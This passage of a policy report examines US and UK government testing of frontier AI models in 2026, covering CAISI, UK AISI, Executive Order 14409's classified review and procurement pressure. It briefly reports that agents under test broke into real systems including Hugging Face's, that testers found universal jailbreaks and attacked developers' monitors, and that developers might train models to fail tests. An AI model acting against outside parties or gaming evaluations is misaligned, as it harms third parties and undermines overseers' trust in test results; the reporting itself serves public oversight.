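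CAISI, the office doing this work, is small and unsettled. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. In April, a new director left within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House.

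Some critics worry that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think the move could bring the office more prominence and perhaps more money. CAISI's independence was already limited because NIST also expects it to help industry develop voluntary standards and to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

### The halt in public reporting

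In June 2026, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies put the order into effect. Tillipman adds that testing continued internally. Hsiao (2026) also describes the instruction in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, citing several people familiar with the matter.

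Publication has since resumed in part. Publications after the halt include:

- 17 July: an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai;
- 23 July: a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, written with UK AISI;
- after mid-August: a report on Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3;
- 24 November: draft guidance, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on measuring how much AI adds to what people can do without it ("SI" is short for "Super Intelligence", the administration's term for AI).

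The Associated Press overstated the halt when it wrote in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research", though the claim is closer to the truth for American models. NIST's list of the centre's publications shows no report devoted to an American model since the joint tests of 2024. That gap had lasted about eighteen months when the halt began, although CAISI was testing American models throughout. The halt therefore removed less than the news coverage suggested, and lifting it completely might not bring back reports on American models.

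American models still appear as comparisons in the reports on Chinese models. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning known browser flaws into working exploits, CAISI scored Mythos Preview at 57%, GPT-5.5 at 41%, Claude Opus 4.8 at 38% and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 at 21%. These scores are useful, but the public cannot learn from them what CAISI found before a launch or how the developer responded.

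In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports on AI systems had stopped. Outsiders also know little about the new voluntary framework. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, officials declined to give key documents about it to a nonprofit that had sued for them.

### Access in Britain

UK AISI also depends on voluntary access. By February 2024, it had begun testing models before their release. That April, it agreed with its US counterpart to run joint tests and share access to models. By October 2024, AISI had published results for four large language models and carried out several pre-release tests.

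Apart from the two joint tests of 2024, AISI is known to have tested models including Claude Opus 4.5 (in an early version), Mythos Preview and GPT-6.2 Astra before release. Its list of posts also includes evaluations of GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, but doesn't show when AISI's access began. The institute signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026, on the same day that CAISI announced its own. AISI's access also extends beyond models. In July 2026 it described attacking the monitors that frontier companies use internally.

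The institute does not routinely publish how long it had with each model, and the periods that are public vary widely. The work on OpenAI's biological safeguards took about three months, while the runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on the hardest simulated network took four days. A few days may be enough to show that a model can do something dangerous, but strengthening a safeguard takes repeated rounds of attack and repair.

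The list of posts includes no case of late or refused access, but this is weak evidence that access has been good. An institute that relies on developers' goodwill has little reason to complain in public, and a refused test produces no results to publish. The one documented case of restricted testing involves a Chinese model. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that the two institutes ran only a selection of cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. They based their overall estimate of its cyber ability on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so the margin of error was wider than for other models.

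Access can also become harder to get after something goes wrong. In the July 2026 incident, AI agents under test acted against real people and organisations. UK AISI had turned off OpenAI's cyber filters and given the agents internet access. It detected the problem on 28 July, contained it within about an hour, and told OpenAI on 3 August. OpenAI (2026) reports that its GPT-5.6 Sol was involved in two of the 19 events and another company's models in the rest. OpenAI then announced a review of how it handles outside testing, including how it assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. The review seems reasonable, but it also means that a government institute's future access depends partly on rules that OpenAI writes.

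Other countries appear to be further behind. NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* lists ten members of an international network of government testing bodies, including Japan, Kenya and Singapore, but the network works on testing methods. Australia's AI Safety Institute agreed with UK AISI in May 2026 to collaborate on best practices and share research findings. Neither arrangement includes a promise of access to unreleased models.

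### What the tests have changed

The best evidence that government testing leads to changes concerns safeguards. During the 2025 work on biological misuse, UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, some by changing how it enforced its policies, and some by retraining the filters. OpenAI reports that UK AISI considered the full system substantially stronger by the end.

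Anthropic redesigned a safeguard after government testers found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets around a model's safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests. The redesign was meant to deal with the whole class of attack, not just the one method the testers found. The testers had examined several versions of Anthropic's filters before it released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and they continued afterwards. Anthropic does not say whether the redesign came before or after a release.

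CAISI made its best-known finding in a product that people were already using. It had early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use a computer for its user, and used that time to learn how the system was built. It then tested the released version and found two previously unknown flaws, which a skilled attacker could have combined with another technique to take over the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them, but early access had not kept them out of the released product.

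All three accounts come from the companies, which chose what to include. NIST and UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* supports them, but mainly by directing readers to the same two company posts. It is also hard to know what would have happened without the government testers, since OpenAI's biological safeguards went through more than 5,000 hours of other testing, which might have caught some of the same weaknesses. Still, the accounts are specific, and the government bodies involved could have objected to them. It is reasonable to believe that the tests improved the safeguards, but not to estimate by how much.

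There is much less evidence that testing affects release dates. None of these accounts mentions a launch that a developer delayed or cancelled because of a government finding. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 while UK AISI was still testing their safeguards. Towards the end of testing, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many alarms, which implies that a skilled team could still find one. UK AISI judged that OpenAI's monitoring would probably catch an attacker who tried.

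OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra after it had beaten UK AISI's hardest simulated network, which makes it a clearer case of a release that followed a worrying result. The institute had tested the model without its cyber safeguards and does not approve or reject models, so the release does not mean that OpenAI ignored a warning. But if a result that strong does not stop a release, probably no voluntary test result would, unless the developer already wanted to wait.

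Developers do sometimes delay releasing a model. Anthropic chose to hold back Mythos Preview. In August 2026 Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety and security controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A government test may have led to a similar delay in private, but outsiders would not necessarily know because CAISI publishes so little about American models.

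### What a government cannot demand

A government cannot make a company join a voluntary agreement or stay in it. The 2024 agreements covered two developers, and the announced US agreements now cover five. Testers can ask for more time, a version without safeguards or access to an internal model, but the developer can refuse. Testers who find a serious flaw cannot order the developer to fix it, and NIST describes the resulting product improvements as voluntary.

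A testing body that finds something alarming can tell the developer, warn other parts of the government, or tell the public. Only telling the public puts outside pressure on a company, and CAISI can no longer do this for American models because of the halt in reporting. UK AISI still can, as it did with GPT-6.2 Astra, although those results appeared after the model's release. The US government has stronger tools, including export controls, but they come from other laws, not these agreements.

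Making testing mandatory would solve only some of the problems with voluntary agreements. A law could require a company to hand over a model for 30 days and forbid its release until testing was complete, but it would be harder to write a law that produced weekly meetings between engineers, test versions built to order, or frank documents about a safeguard's known weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI both credit such close cooperation for much of what the testers found, and a company that resented the process could comply with the law while cooperating very little.

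## The US classified process for designating models

Under the testing agreements, CAISI and each developer decide together which models count as "major". In Executive Order 14409, Trump gave a similar decision to the director of the NSA, who relies on classified tests of a model's hacking ability. The rules for this take up less than a page of the Federal Register, almost all in Section 3. They leave the practical arrangements with developers to a separate framework, which the White House finished in August 2026 and did not publish.

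### Who decides, and on what basis

Section 3 gave three officials 60 days, until 1 August, to build the system. They were the Secretary of the Treasury; the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense), acting through the NSA director; and the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. They had to consult several other officials, including the National Cyber Director, who heads the White House's cyber office, and the director of NIST, CAISI's parent body.

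Under Section 3(a), these officials must "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". They must also determine the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The order contains no number, list of tasks or description of what a model above the threshold can do. The Congressional Research Service points out that the order does not define "covered frontier model". The officials can therefore change the tests or raise the threshold without a new order. This flexibility is useful because cyber tests become too easy for models within months, but outsiders would not learn of a change.

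In this clause, "classified" describes the benchmarking process. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that the thresholds are also classified, which fits the text because the process produces them. Officials are to share "such assessments" with developers and researchers "as appropriate". "Such assessments" seems to mean a model's results, not the tests or the threshold, and officials decide how much to share. A developer could therefore learn that its model is covered without learning how far above the threshold it scored.

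The NSA director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the CISA director and, where appropriate, others from the Department of War. None of them has a veto. The phrase "such a determination" comes just after the words about the threshold, so on a strict reading the director chooses only the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists reads the clause as also covering the decision on each model. That is the more sensible reading, because no other clause names an official to make that decision.

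The director does not have to consult the Commerce Department or NIST about a designation. CAISI had been testing unreleased models for nearly two years when Trump signed the order, but it has no guaranteed say. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a fight inside the White House, in the week after the signing, over who would review the most powerful models.

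The director can also designate a model under Section 3(a) without a request from its developer. The NSA could, for example, test a released model through the company's ordinary paid service and designate it. Before release, officials would usually need the developer's help to run any test. Section 3(b)(i) lets developers ask the government whether a model "under development" meets the designation, which helps a company that wants an answer before it plans a launch.

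Designation alone places no duty on the developer, so a company would not have to hand anything over even if the NSA designated its model against its wishes. Designation matters inside the government because, under Section 2, CISA is to help agencies, local authorities and infrastructure operators obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate".

### The 30-day period

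Under Section 3(b)(ii), developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they intend to pass it to "other trusted partners". The word "other" implies that the government is the first trusted partner. Press reports often misreported the period as 30 days before public release. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, does so, and CBS News wrote of previews before models "are released to the public". The Congressional Research Service correctly describes the period as preceding release to other trusted partners.

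Suppose a developer plans to give a model to banks and utilities on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 December. Under the order, government access could begin on 1 September, 30 days before the banks and utilities receive the model and 91 days before the public launch. If the 30 days were counted back from the public launch instead, access would begin on 1 November, a month after the banks and utilities had received the model.

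The order does not require a partner stage or set its length. If a developer goes straight to public release, there is no partner date to count back from, and the order provides no alternative. The 30 days of access are a maximum, so a single day would comply. No clause covers what happens if officials have not finished when the period ends.

Government access is subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. These protect developers, who would be sharing their most valuable asset. The Congressional Research Service notes that participating firms may still face more probing questions about a model's architecture, training data and red-team results.

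Section 3(b)(iii) has developers and the government choose the trusted partners together, to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure. It sets no eligibility criteria and provides no way to settle disagreements. Trusted partners get a head start on fixing flaws, which could also let a security company build a product before its competitors.

### No licence and no right of challenge

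Section 3(c) bars any reading of Section 3 that authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The clause applies only to that section, and Section 5(a) preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, so Section 3(c) did not prevent the export-control directive that Anthropic received ten days after the signing.

Under Section 5(c), the order creates no "right or benefit, substantive or procedural, enforceable at law or in equity" against the government. A developer cannot sue on the ground that officials broke the order, for instance by keeping a model for 40 days or designating one that scored below the threshold. The same applies to a company left off the list of trusted partners. Presidents routinely include this clause in executive orders, and it does not remove rights a company has under a statute or contract. But it has more effect here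 than usual, because a developer that cannot see the threshold would also struggle to show that officials had misapplied it.

### How 90 days became 30

The draft that Trump was due to sign on 21 May asked developers for more. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published the day before, describes a version that asked them to show officials new models at least 90 days before public release. Some infrastructure providers would also get access. The government would use several layers of review to decide which models were covered and then assess them.

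Trump called off the signing while executives he had invited were travelling to Washington for it, according to Fortune (2026). Between the previous night and that morning he had spoken with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and David Sacks, his former AI "czar", who was still advising him. One source in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) said the main reason for the delay was that Trump "just hates regulation". Trump himself said of the order that he "didn't like certain aspects of it", according to Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026).

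WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* gives a more specific reason: AI companies and Sacks had warned that a 90-day review was too burdensome for such a fast-moving industry. This account best fits the changes to the text, since LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity* found that the signed order "virtually mirrors" the earlier one except for the shorter period. Trump signed it privately on 2 June, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a note by the law firm Taft. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico's description of the shortened review as the AI industry's "latest victory". Anthropic publicly welcomed the order and offered to help carry it out.

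Comparing the two numbers may overstate what the government gave up. If Axios described the draft accurately, the period was originally counted back from public release and is now counted back from release to trusted partners, which could give the government access earlier. A model that spent 60 days with trusted partners could still reach officials 90 days before the public, as under the draft. The period would also have changed from a minimum to a maximum, which weakened it further. But Arnold & Porter described the draft period as "up to" 90 days, so the draft may not have set a minimum.

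### The August framework

The framework was supposed to fill many of the gaps in Section 3. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A White House official said the administration was talking to "many more" companies.

White House staff went through the document with invited companies on 4 August. Forlini's sources named Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, adds Google, but cites a source who said only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. Both accounts could be right, because Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) mentions more than one meeting that day.

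Even the companies in the room did not get a copy. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), from 9 September, reports that they had sent edits to the earlier draft but could not scan or photograph the final text, and were essentially relying on memory. What outsiders know comes from these companies and other unnamed people. The fullest account is Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on the day of the briefing:

- A covered frontier model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".
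- During the 30-day review, models stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, not a single office.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were close to public release. This makes the tests more realistic but leaves less time to fix any problems before release.

It is unclear whose employees Axios meant when it wrote that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan tentatively took this to mean the developer's staff, which would be a serious restriction because companies use their unreleased models internally. But the order calls for insider-risk protections when the government has a model, so the limits may apply to government employees instead.

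The framework's reported definition does not quite match the order. The order's threshold covers only cyber capability, while "national security risks" could include help with biological weapons. "State-of-the-art" is also relative, so a model overtaken by better ones would no longer be state of the art, even if it stayed above a fixed cyber threshold. It is unclear whether the framework's definition replaces the NSA's threshold or adds to it. In September, one of Axios' sources described the definition as the government telling companies that they know when they are making a new frontier model, "you know what I mean". If that is accurate, companies first choose which models to submit, and the classified tests apply only to those models.

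The same September report listed other gaps. Companies still did not know how to approach the government or who would review their models. It was also unclear which organisations would become trusted partners, or whether any foreign government could be one. The final text had no process for publicly reporting real-world incidents that advanced models cause before release. Such an incident had happened in July, when OpenAI's models, one of them unreleased, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

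| | May draft, as reported | Signed order | August framework, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government access | At least 90 days (Axios) or up to 90 (Arnold & Porter) | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days |
| Access comes before | Public release | Release to other trusted partners | Release, stage unclear |
| Models covered | Decided through several layers of review | Models above a classified cyber threshold | Closed, state-of-the-art models with national security risks |
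| Open-weight models | Not reported | Not mentioned | Excluded |

### Where the exclusion of open models comes from

The framework excludes open-weight models, but the order covers them because Section 3 refers to "AI models" without distinguishing open from closed ones. The exclusion appears only in reports about the framework. Politico's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) and Axios reported it separately, although both outlets may have relied on people from the same meetings. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) adds that, under an explicit clause, nothing in the framework restricts open models once they are released.

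The White House could therefore reverse the exclusion without amending the order, and outsiders might not find out. Under the order's wording, the NSA director could still designate an open-weight model that passed the threshold.

Excluding open models makes sense after release, when anyone can download them. But a preview of an open model before release would be at least as useful as a preview of a closed one, because the developer cannot recall the weights later. Axios reports that Nvidia staff attended the August meetings, and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, an advocate of open models, had met Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick the week before. The timing suggests that Huang may have influenced the exclusion, but no report shows that he asked for it.

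### Whether the framework has been released or used

The White House told companies on 4 August that it would not publish the framework. According to Semafor, officials also said they would hold a public event to promote it later that month. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished in September, and Conner reported the same on 13 October. Unnamed sources have leaked parts of it, but none of these outlets has published the text.

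The government was reviewing models before the framework existed. In June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 at first only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first request of its kind to an American company before a launch. OpenAI released the model more widely on 9 July. Later that month, Google said it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model.

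OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the clearest known case since the framework was finished. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, confirmed in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) that the administration had reviewed the model. He called the review a "productive process" and noted that it was voluntary, adding "But we of course did it." OpenAI released the model on 3 September, 30 days after the August briefing. A full 30-day review before release would have had to start on the day of the briefing, so officials probably either started earlier, under the informal arrangements, or took less time.

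The public knows little else about that review. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, reports that Astra had reached the company's own "Critical" level for cybersecurity, but does not mention a government review or designation. In his interview, Altman does not say whether the NSA director designated the model, what the reviewers found, or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result. The interview is good evidence that a leading developer cooperates, but it gives little indication of what the cooperation achieves.

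### The case for secrecy

The administration has offered almost no public argument for keeping the framework private. It did not respond when Semafor asked for its reasons, and Forlini could not determine whether those reasons concerned national security. There is still a reasonable case for secrecy, but it is much stronger for the tests than for the rest of the process.

Good cyber tests may contain working attack methods or unpatched flaws, so publishing them would help attackers. Even the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that strongly criticises the framework, accepts that officials should withhold such information.

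Publishing the tests would also make them less reliable, because a developer could train a model on the tasks. A company that saw designation as a delay might train its model to fail, or submit a version that scored just below the threshold, while one that expected customers to prefer a "government-approved" model might train it to pass. In both cases, the score would be a poor measure of how well the model could attack a real network.

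A developer might also treat a published test as a checklist. If it knew that officials tested only for attacks on corporate networks, it might put less effort into testing for attacks on power stations. A secret test gives it more reason to look for dangers of every kind.

Secrecy protects the threshold less well than it protects the tasks. A developer can ask about models still in development, so it could submit five successively stronger versions, learn whether each was covered, and work out roughly where the threshold was. The request for nearly finished models limits this, but the company still gets another answer with each new release. Large developers would learn the most because they release models most often, while a company submitting its first model would have no earlier answers to learn from.

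None of these arguments justifies withholding the framework itself. Knowing how long a review lasts, who conducts it or how to apply to be a trusted partner would not help anyone pass a hacking test, and the administration has never suggested that it would. The administration treats the framework as unclassified but chooses not to release it.

### What developers, Congress and the public cannot check

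Secrecy may undermine the government's aims. A voluntary scheme works only if developers join, and Semafor reports industry concern that companies left out of the briefing may not take part because they know too little about the scheme. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, argues that a developer should be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether the government will review its model. Companies can't predict this if the threshold is hidden, and they may not be able to predict it from the framework's vague definition either.

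According to Nolan, smaller and open-weight developers also fear that the framework will steer customers towards closed models that appear to have government approval. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, and that a coalition from both left and right wants the text published. A Washington Examiner opinion piece, *The White House gave Big Tech an AI cheat sheet*, makes a similar complaint about competition. The framework could also give companies outside it an advantage, since they do not have to wait for a review. Secrecy makes it hard to tell which effect is larger.

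Section 3 does not require any report to Congress on the process, public or classified, although lawmakers can ask for briefings. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsors a bill to create a civilian-led system, told Fortune that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned".

Cato's main objection is that secret tests cannot reassure the public. It sees evaluation as a way for someone other than the developer to check the developer's safety claims and announce the result. That fairly describes many testing schemes, but the stated purpose of Trump's order is to secure computer systems and protect American technology. A secret review could still help with that, for example by helping a hospital patch its network. Cato's objection becomes much stronger if a company or the White House cites a completed review as evidence that a model is safe, because nobody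 outside could check what the review had covered.

Outsiders also cannot rule out favouritism, because there is no published standard or record of outcomes against which to check a decision. Cato notes that they may suspect political connections whether officials let a model through or restrict one, as happened to Anthropic's models in June. None of the public accounts contains evidence that officials have used the framework to help or punish a company. The combination of roles that the Federation of American Scientists criticises also means that nobody independent of the NSA director would necessarily notice a mistake.

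The critics who want the process published disagree about how much regulation there should be. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that favours enforceable rules, objected that "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who fears too much regulation, called the result a "de facto licensing regime" and predicted that it would prove "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. People with such different aims are unlikely to share a hidden motive for wanting publication, though their agreement does not prove that publication would be harmless.

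### Proposals for partial disclosure

Several critics would keep the tests secret but publish much of the rest of the process. De Mooy cites export controls as a precedent. For decades the US government has published the technical limits above which its rules apply, such as encryption key lengths and computer performance figures, while keeping its assessment methods classified. This let companies work out their obligations without seeing how officials judged the danger.

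For AI, she proposes an unclassified account of which capabilities lead to designation, what evidence the NSA director needs and how the director decides. The tests would stay in what amounts to a classified annex. She accepts that companies can design models to stay below a published compute threshold, so she would use one only as a first screen. She would combine it with tests of dangerous capabilities and a power to update the criteria.

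Her other proposals concern what happens during and after a review:

- a maximum length, after which the developer may release the model unless officials invoke a specific legal power;
- a fixed list of outcomes, from "proceed" to restriction under a named law, each with written reasons;
- public criteria for early access, which about 100 organisations had in early August without any published rules;
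- an appeal to a different government authority, with secrets removed from the explanation that the developer receives;
- yearly statistics on how many models officials reviewed, how long they took and what they decided.

She would also make officials notify Congress or an inspector general if they failed to publish these reports. If the failures continued, the scheme would lapse or require renewal.

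The statistics would be easy to publish but less informative than they seem. There are so few frontier developers that readers could often guess which company a figure referred to, and the numbers would be too small to expose favouritism. Suppose officials reviewed twelve models in a year, six from companies close to the White House and six from others, and delayed one from the first group and three from the second. Even if the four delays had fallen at random, the first group would have had one or none about 27% of the time. In a single disputed case, written reasons and an appeal would be more useful than statistics.

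An appeal would not conflict with Section 5(c), which concerns rights that a court can enforce. The White House could provide for review by another agency in the framework itself. However, formal decisions to "proceed" or "delay" would begin to resemble the licensing that Section 3(c) of the order rules out, even if they were fairer than an informal phone call. The developer would have to remain free to leave the process and release its model anyway.

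The Federation of American Scientists focuses on independent checks of the government's technical work. Under its plan, the Defense Department would appoint centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute to do the assessments. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do under FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services. The Federation acknowledges that independent assessment would take extra time and money, but notes that the centres already have secure facilities, technical staff and defence contracts. After consulting the NSA and CISA, NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does.

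The two proposals solve different problems. An outside assessor with a security clearance could catch a badly designed test, which annual statistics would not, but the public would still have to trust that the assessor did its job. Publishing the criteria and reasons, as De Mooy proposes, would let companies and researchers challenge the standard but not examine the tests behind it. A government could adopt both. Cato asks for less than either proposal. It wants the government to publish the definitions and criteria and withhold only details that would help an attacker.

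The administration has said little publicly in reply. A White House official told Axios in August that unclassified status does not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". In September, the administration said only that the White House was still working with industry to carry out the framework. The August reply is legally correct, since the order does not require publication, but it does not explain what harm publication would do. The order does not forbid publication either, so the White House could release the framework without a new order or an act of Congress.

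## Government contracts and export controls behind the voluntary label

A developer that declines to join the August framework breaks no rule, because Executive Order 14409 disclaims any licensing requirement and sets no penalty. But the government buys AI from most leading developers and has legal power over their exports. In the first half of 2026 it used both its purchasing and its export powers against Anthropic, first in a dispute over contract terms and then in one over a model's safeguards. Neither dispute began with a refusal to let officials test a model, but other developers could still see how much an unhappy administration could do and how quickly it could act.

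### How buying can become a rule

Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, published her argument three weeks after Trump signed the order. She asks why OpenAI promised the government early access to its covered models within days of the signing, and why Altman wrote that the order "gets the balance right", although it could not compel his company to do anything. One reason she gives is that companies that join early can help write the terms. Another is that the main frontier developers already sell to the federal government and want to sell more. The federal government is the largest buyer, and while an ordinary customer can only take its business elsewhere, the government also writes the purchasing rules and decides who may sell.

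Tillipman describes three ways a voluntary framework could become a condition of selling to the government. One is for Congress to write the condition into a statute, as it did for accessibility. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires agencies to buy information technology that people with disabilities can use. Vendors had to document that their products complied, and other large buyers began asking for the same documents. Vendors found it cheaper to make one accessible product than separate federal and commercial versions, so the law also changed products that the government never bought. No statute backs the frontier framework, and Tillipman thinks it may never get one.

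The President can get a similar result through executive purchasing rules, by issuing an order that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turns into instructions for agencies to write into their contracts. After Trump's order against "woke AI", OMB issued a memo on "unbiased AI principles", and the Department of Energy then told its contracting officers to insert an AI clause in applicable contracts. The department treats compliance as material to winning the contract and getting paid, and a company that breaks the clause may lose the contract.

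The third route is through individual contracts. An agency can mention the framework in the criteria for one purchase, or consider participation when it judges whether a bidder is fit to hold a contract. A prime contractor, the firm that signs with the government, can demand that its suppliers participate. This route is the hardest for outsiders to track because the evidence is spread across thousands of purchases.

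Agencies can use participation as a pass/fail condition or as a scoring advantage. Suppose an agency scores bids out of 100 and gives 5 of those points to developers that have put a model through government review. A developer that declined review and scored 84 on everything else would lose to a rival that took part and scored 80, because the rival's total would be 85. The developer would still win if the rival had scored only 74 on everything else. Under a pass/fail condition, the developer would lose whatever its score. Tillipman thinks a scoring advantage is often more powerful at first, because it changes behaviour before anyone announces a mandate. Bidders can't know how close the competition will be, so even a few points are a reason to take part.

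A pass/fail condition would currently be awkward to write. The August framework reportedly covers only closed, state-of-the-art models, so a vendor with an open-weight or less capable model would have nothing to submit. An agency would have to exempt such vendors or go without their bids. A scoring advantage would be less of a problem, but it would still reward companies for having a model that officials want to review.

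Contract terms also affect companies that have no contract with the government. The Department of Energy's AI clause applies to subcontractors at every tier. Even without such a clause, a prime contractor certifies that it meets its contract's requirements. If a supplier's failure makes that certification false, the contractor may be liable under the False Claims Act, which penalises false claims for federal money. Prime contractors therefore have good reason to copy their own duties into subcontracts, reseller agreements and the terms on which they use a model. For example, a software firm might want to sell the department a document-search tool that runs on a frontier model. The firm needs assurances from the model's developer before it can give its own, even though the developer has no contract with the department. If the developer refuses, the firm can switch to another model.

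### FedRAMP as a precedent

Tillipman's main precedent is FedRAMP (the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program), which went through three stages:

1. OMB issued guidance on how agencies should authorise cloud services.
2. Agencies came to rely on the common security baseline, and authorisation quickly became a practical requirement for selling cloud services to the government.
3. Congress put the programme into law with the FedRAMP Authorization Act.

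Agencies did not need a legal mandate to reach the second stage. Most could not assess a cloud service thoroughly themselves, and a central authorisation saved each one from repeating the work. An official who bought an authorised service was also safer if something went wrong. These reasons apply at least as strongly to frontier models, which CAISI has already agreed to help the GSA evaluate.

Tillipman's other precedent, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, took longer. This security scheme for defence contractors grew out of a 2010 executive order on handling sensitive but unclassified information, and a standard contract clause now enforces it. Industry opposition narrowed the scheme and delayed it for years. Tillipman does not count federal schemes that stayed voluntary, so her two cases show that a policy can become a requirement, but not how often this happens.

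The frontier framework also differs from FedRAMP in several ways. FedRAMP's requirements are public, so a company can prepare for them, while the threshold for a covered frontier model is classified. A cloud company without FedRAMP authorisation can still sell to customers outside the federal government, but a review before release can delay a model for all customers, so a similar purchasing condition would interfere much more with a developer's commercial business. Designation is also a warning about a model's capabilities rather than an endorsement, and Tillipman expects the useful credential to be having gone through the process.

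When she wrote, participation was not required, and the White House did not finish the framework until August. It is unclear whether any agency has written participation into a contract since then. A new government-wide regulation would be easy to find, but a scoring factor in a single purchase or a line in a subcontract could go unnoticed. Her argument is therefore a forecast, though a plausible one.

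National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which Trump issued within days of the executive order, is closer to an explicit threat. According to Tillipman, it directs defence and intelligence agencies to terminate contracts, where lawful, with companies that show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with the memorandum's AI policies, including contracts on which such a company is only a subcontractor. A developer that declined a single review would probably not meet the conditions for termination, because an agency needs both a pattern of conduct and lawful grounds, and Tillipman does not list joining the review framework among the memorandum's policies. The risk would be greater for a developer already arguing with the Pentagon about something else.

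### The supply chain risk dispute

Anthropic had been arguing with the Department of War since the autumn of 2025 over how the military could use Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the undisputed facts. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. The department then asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

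On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that Congress created to keep saboteurs out of national security systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on 3 March.

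The department's case rested on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries. He argued that AI models are easy to manipulate and that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He also cited the company's insistence on terms stricter than the law, its "increasingly hostile" statements to the press, and its questioning of how the military had used Claude in one operation. Anthropic replied that it cannot see, change or switch off a model running on the department's systems, and that the department tests each new model before using it. The government did not rebut this evidence.

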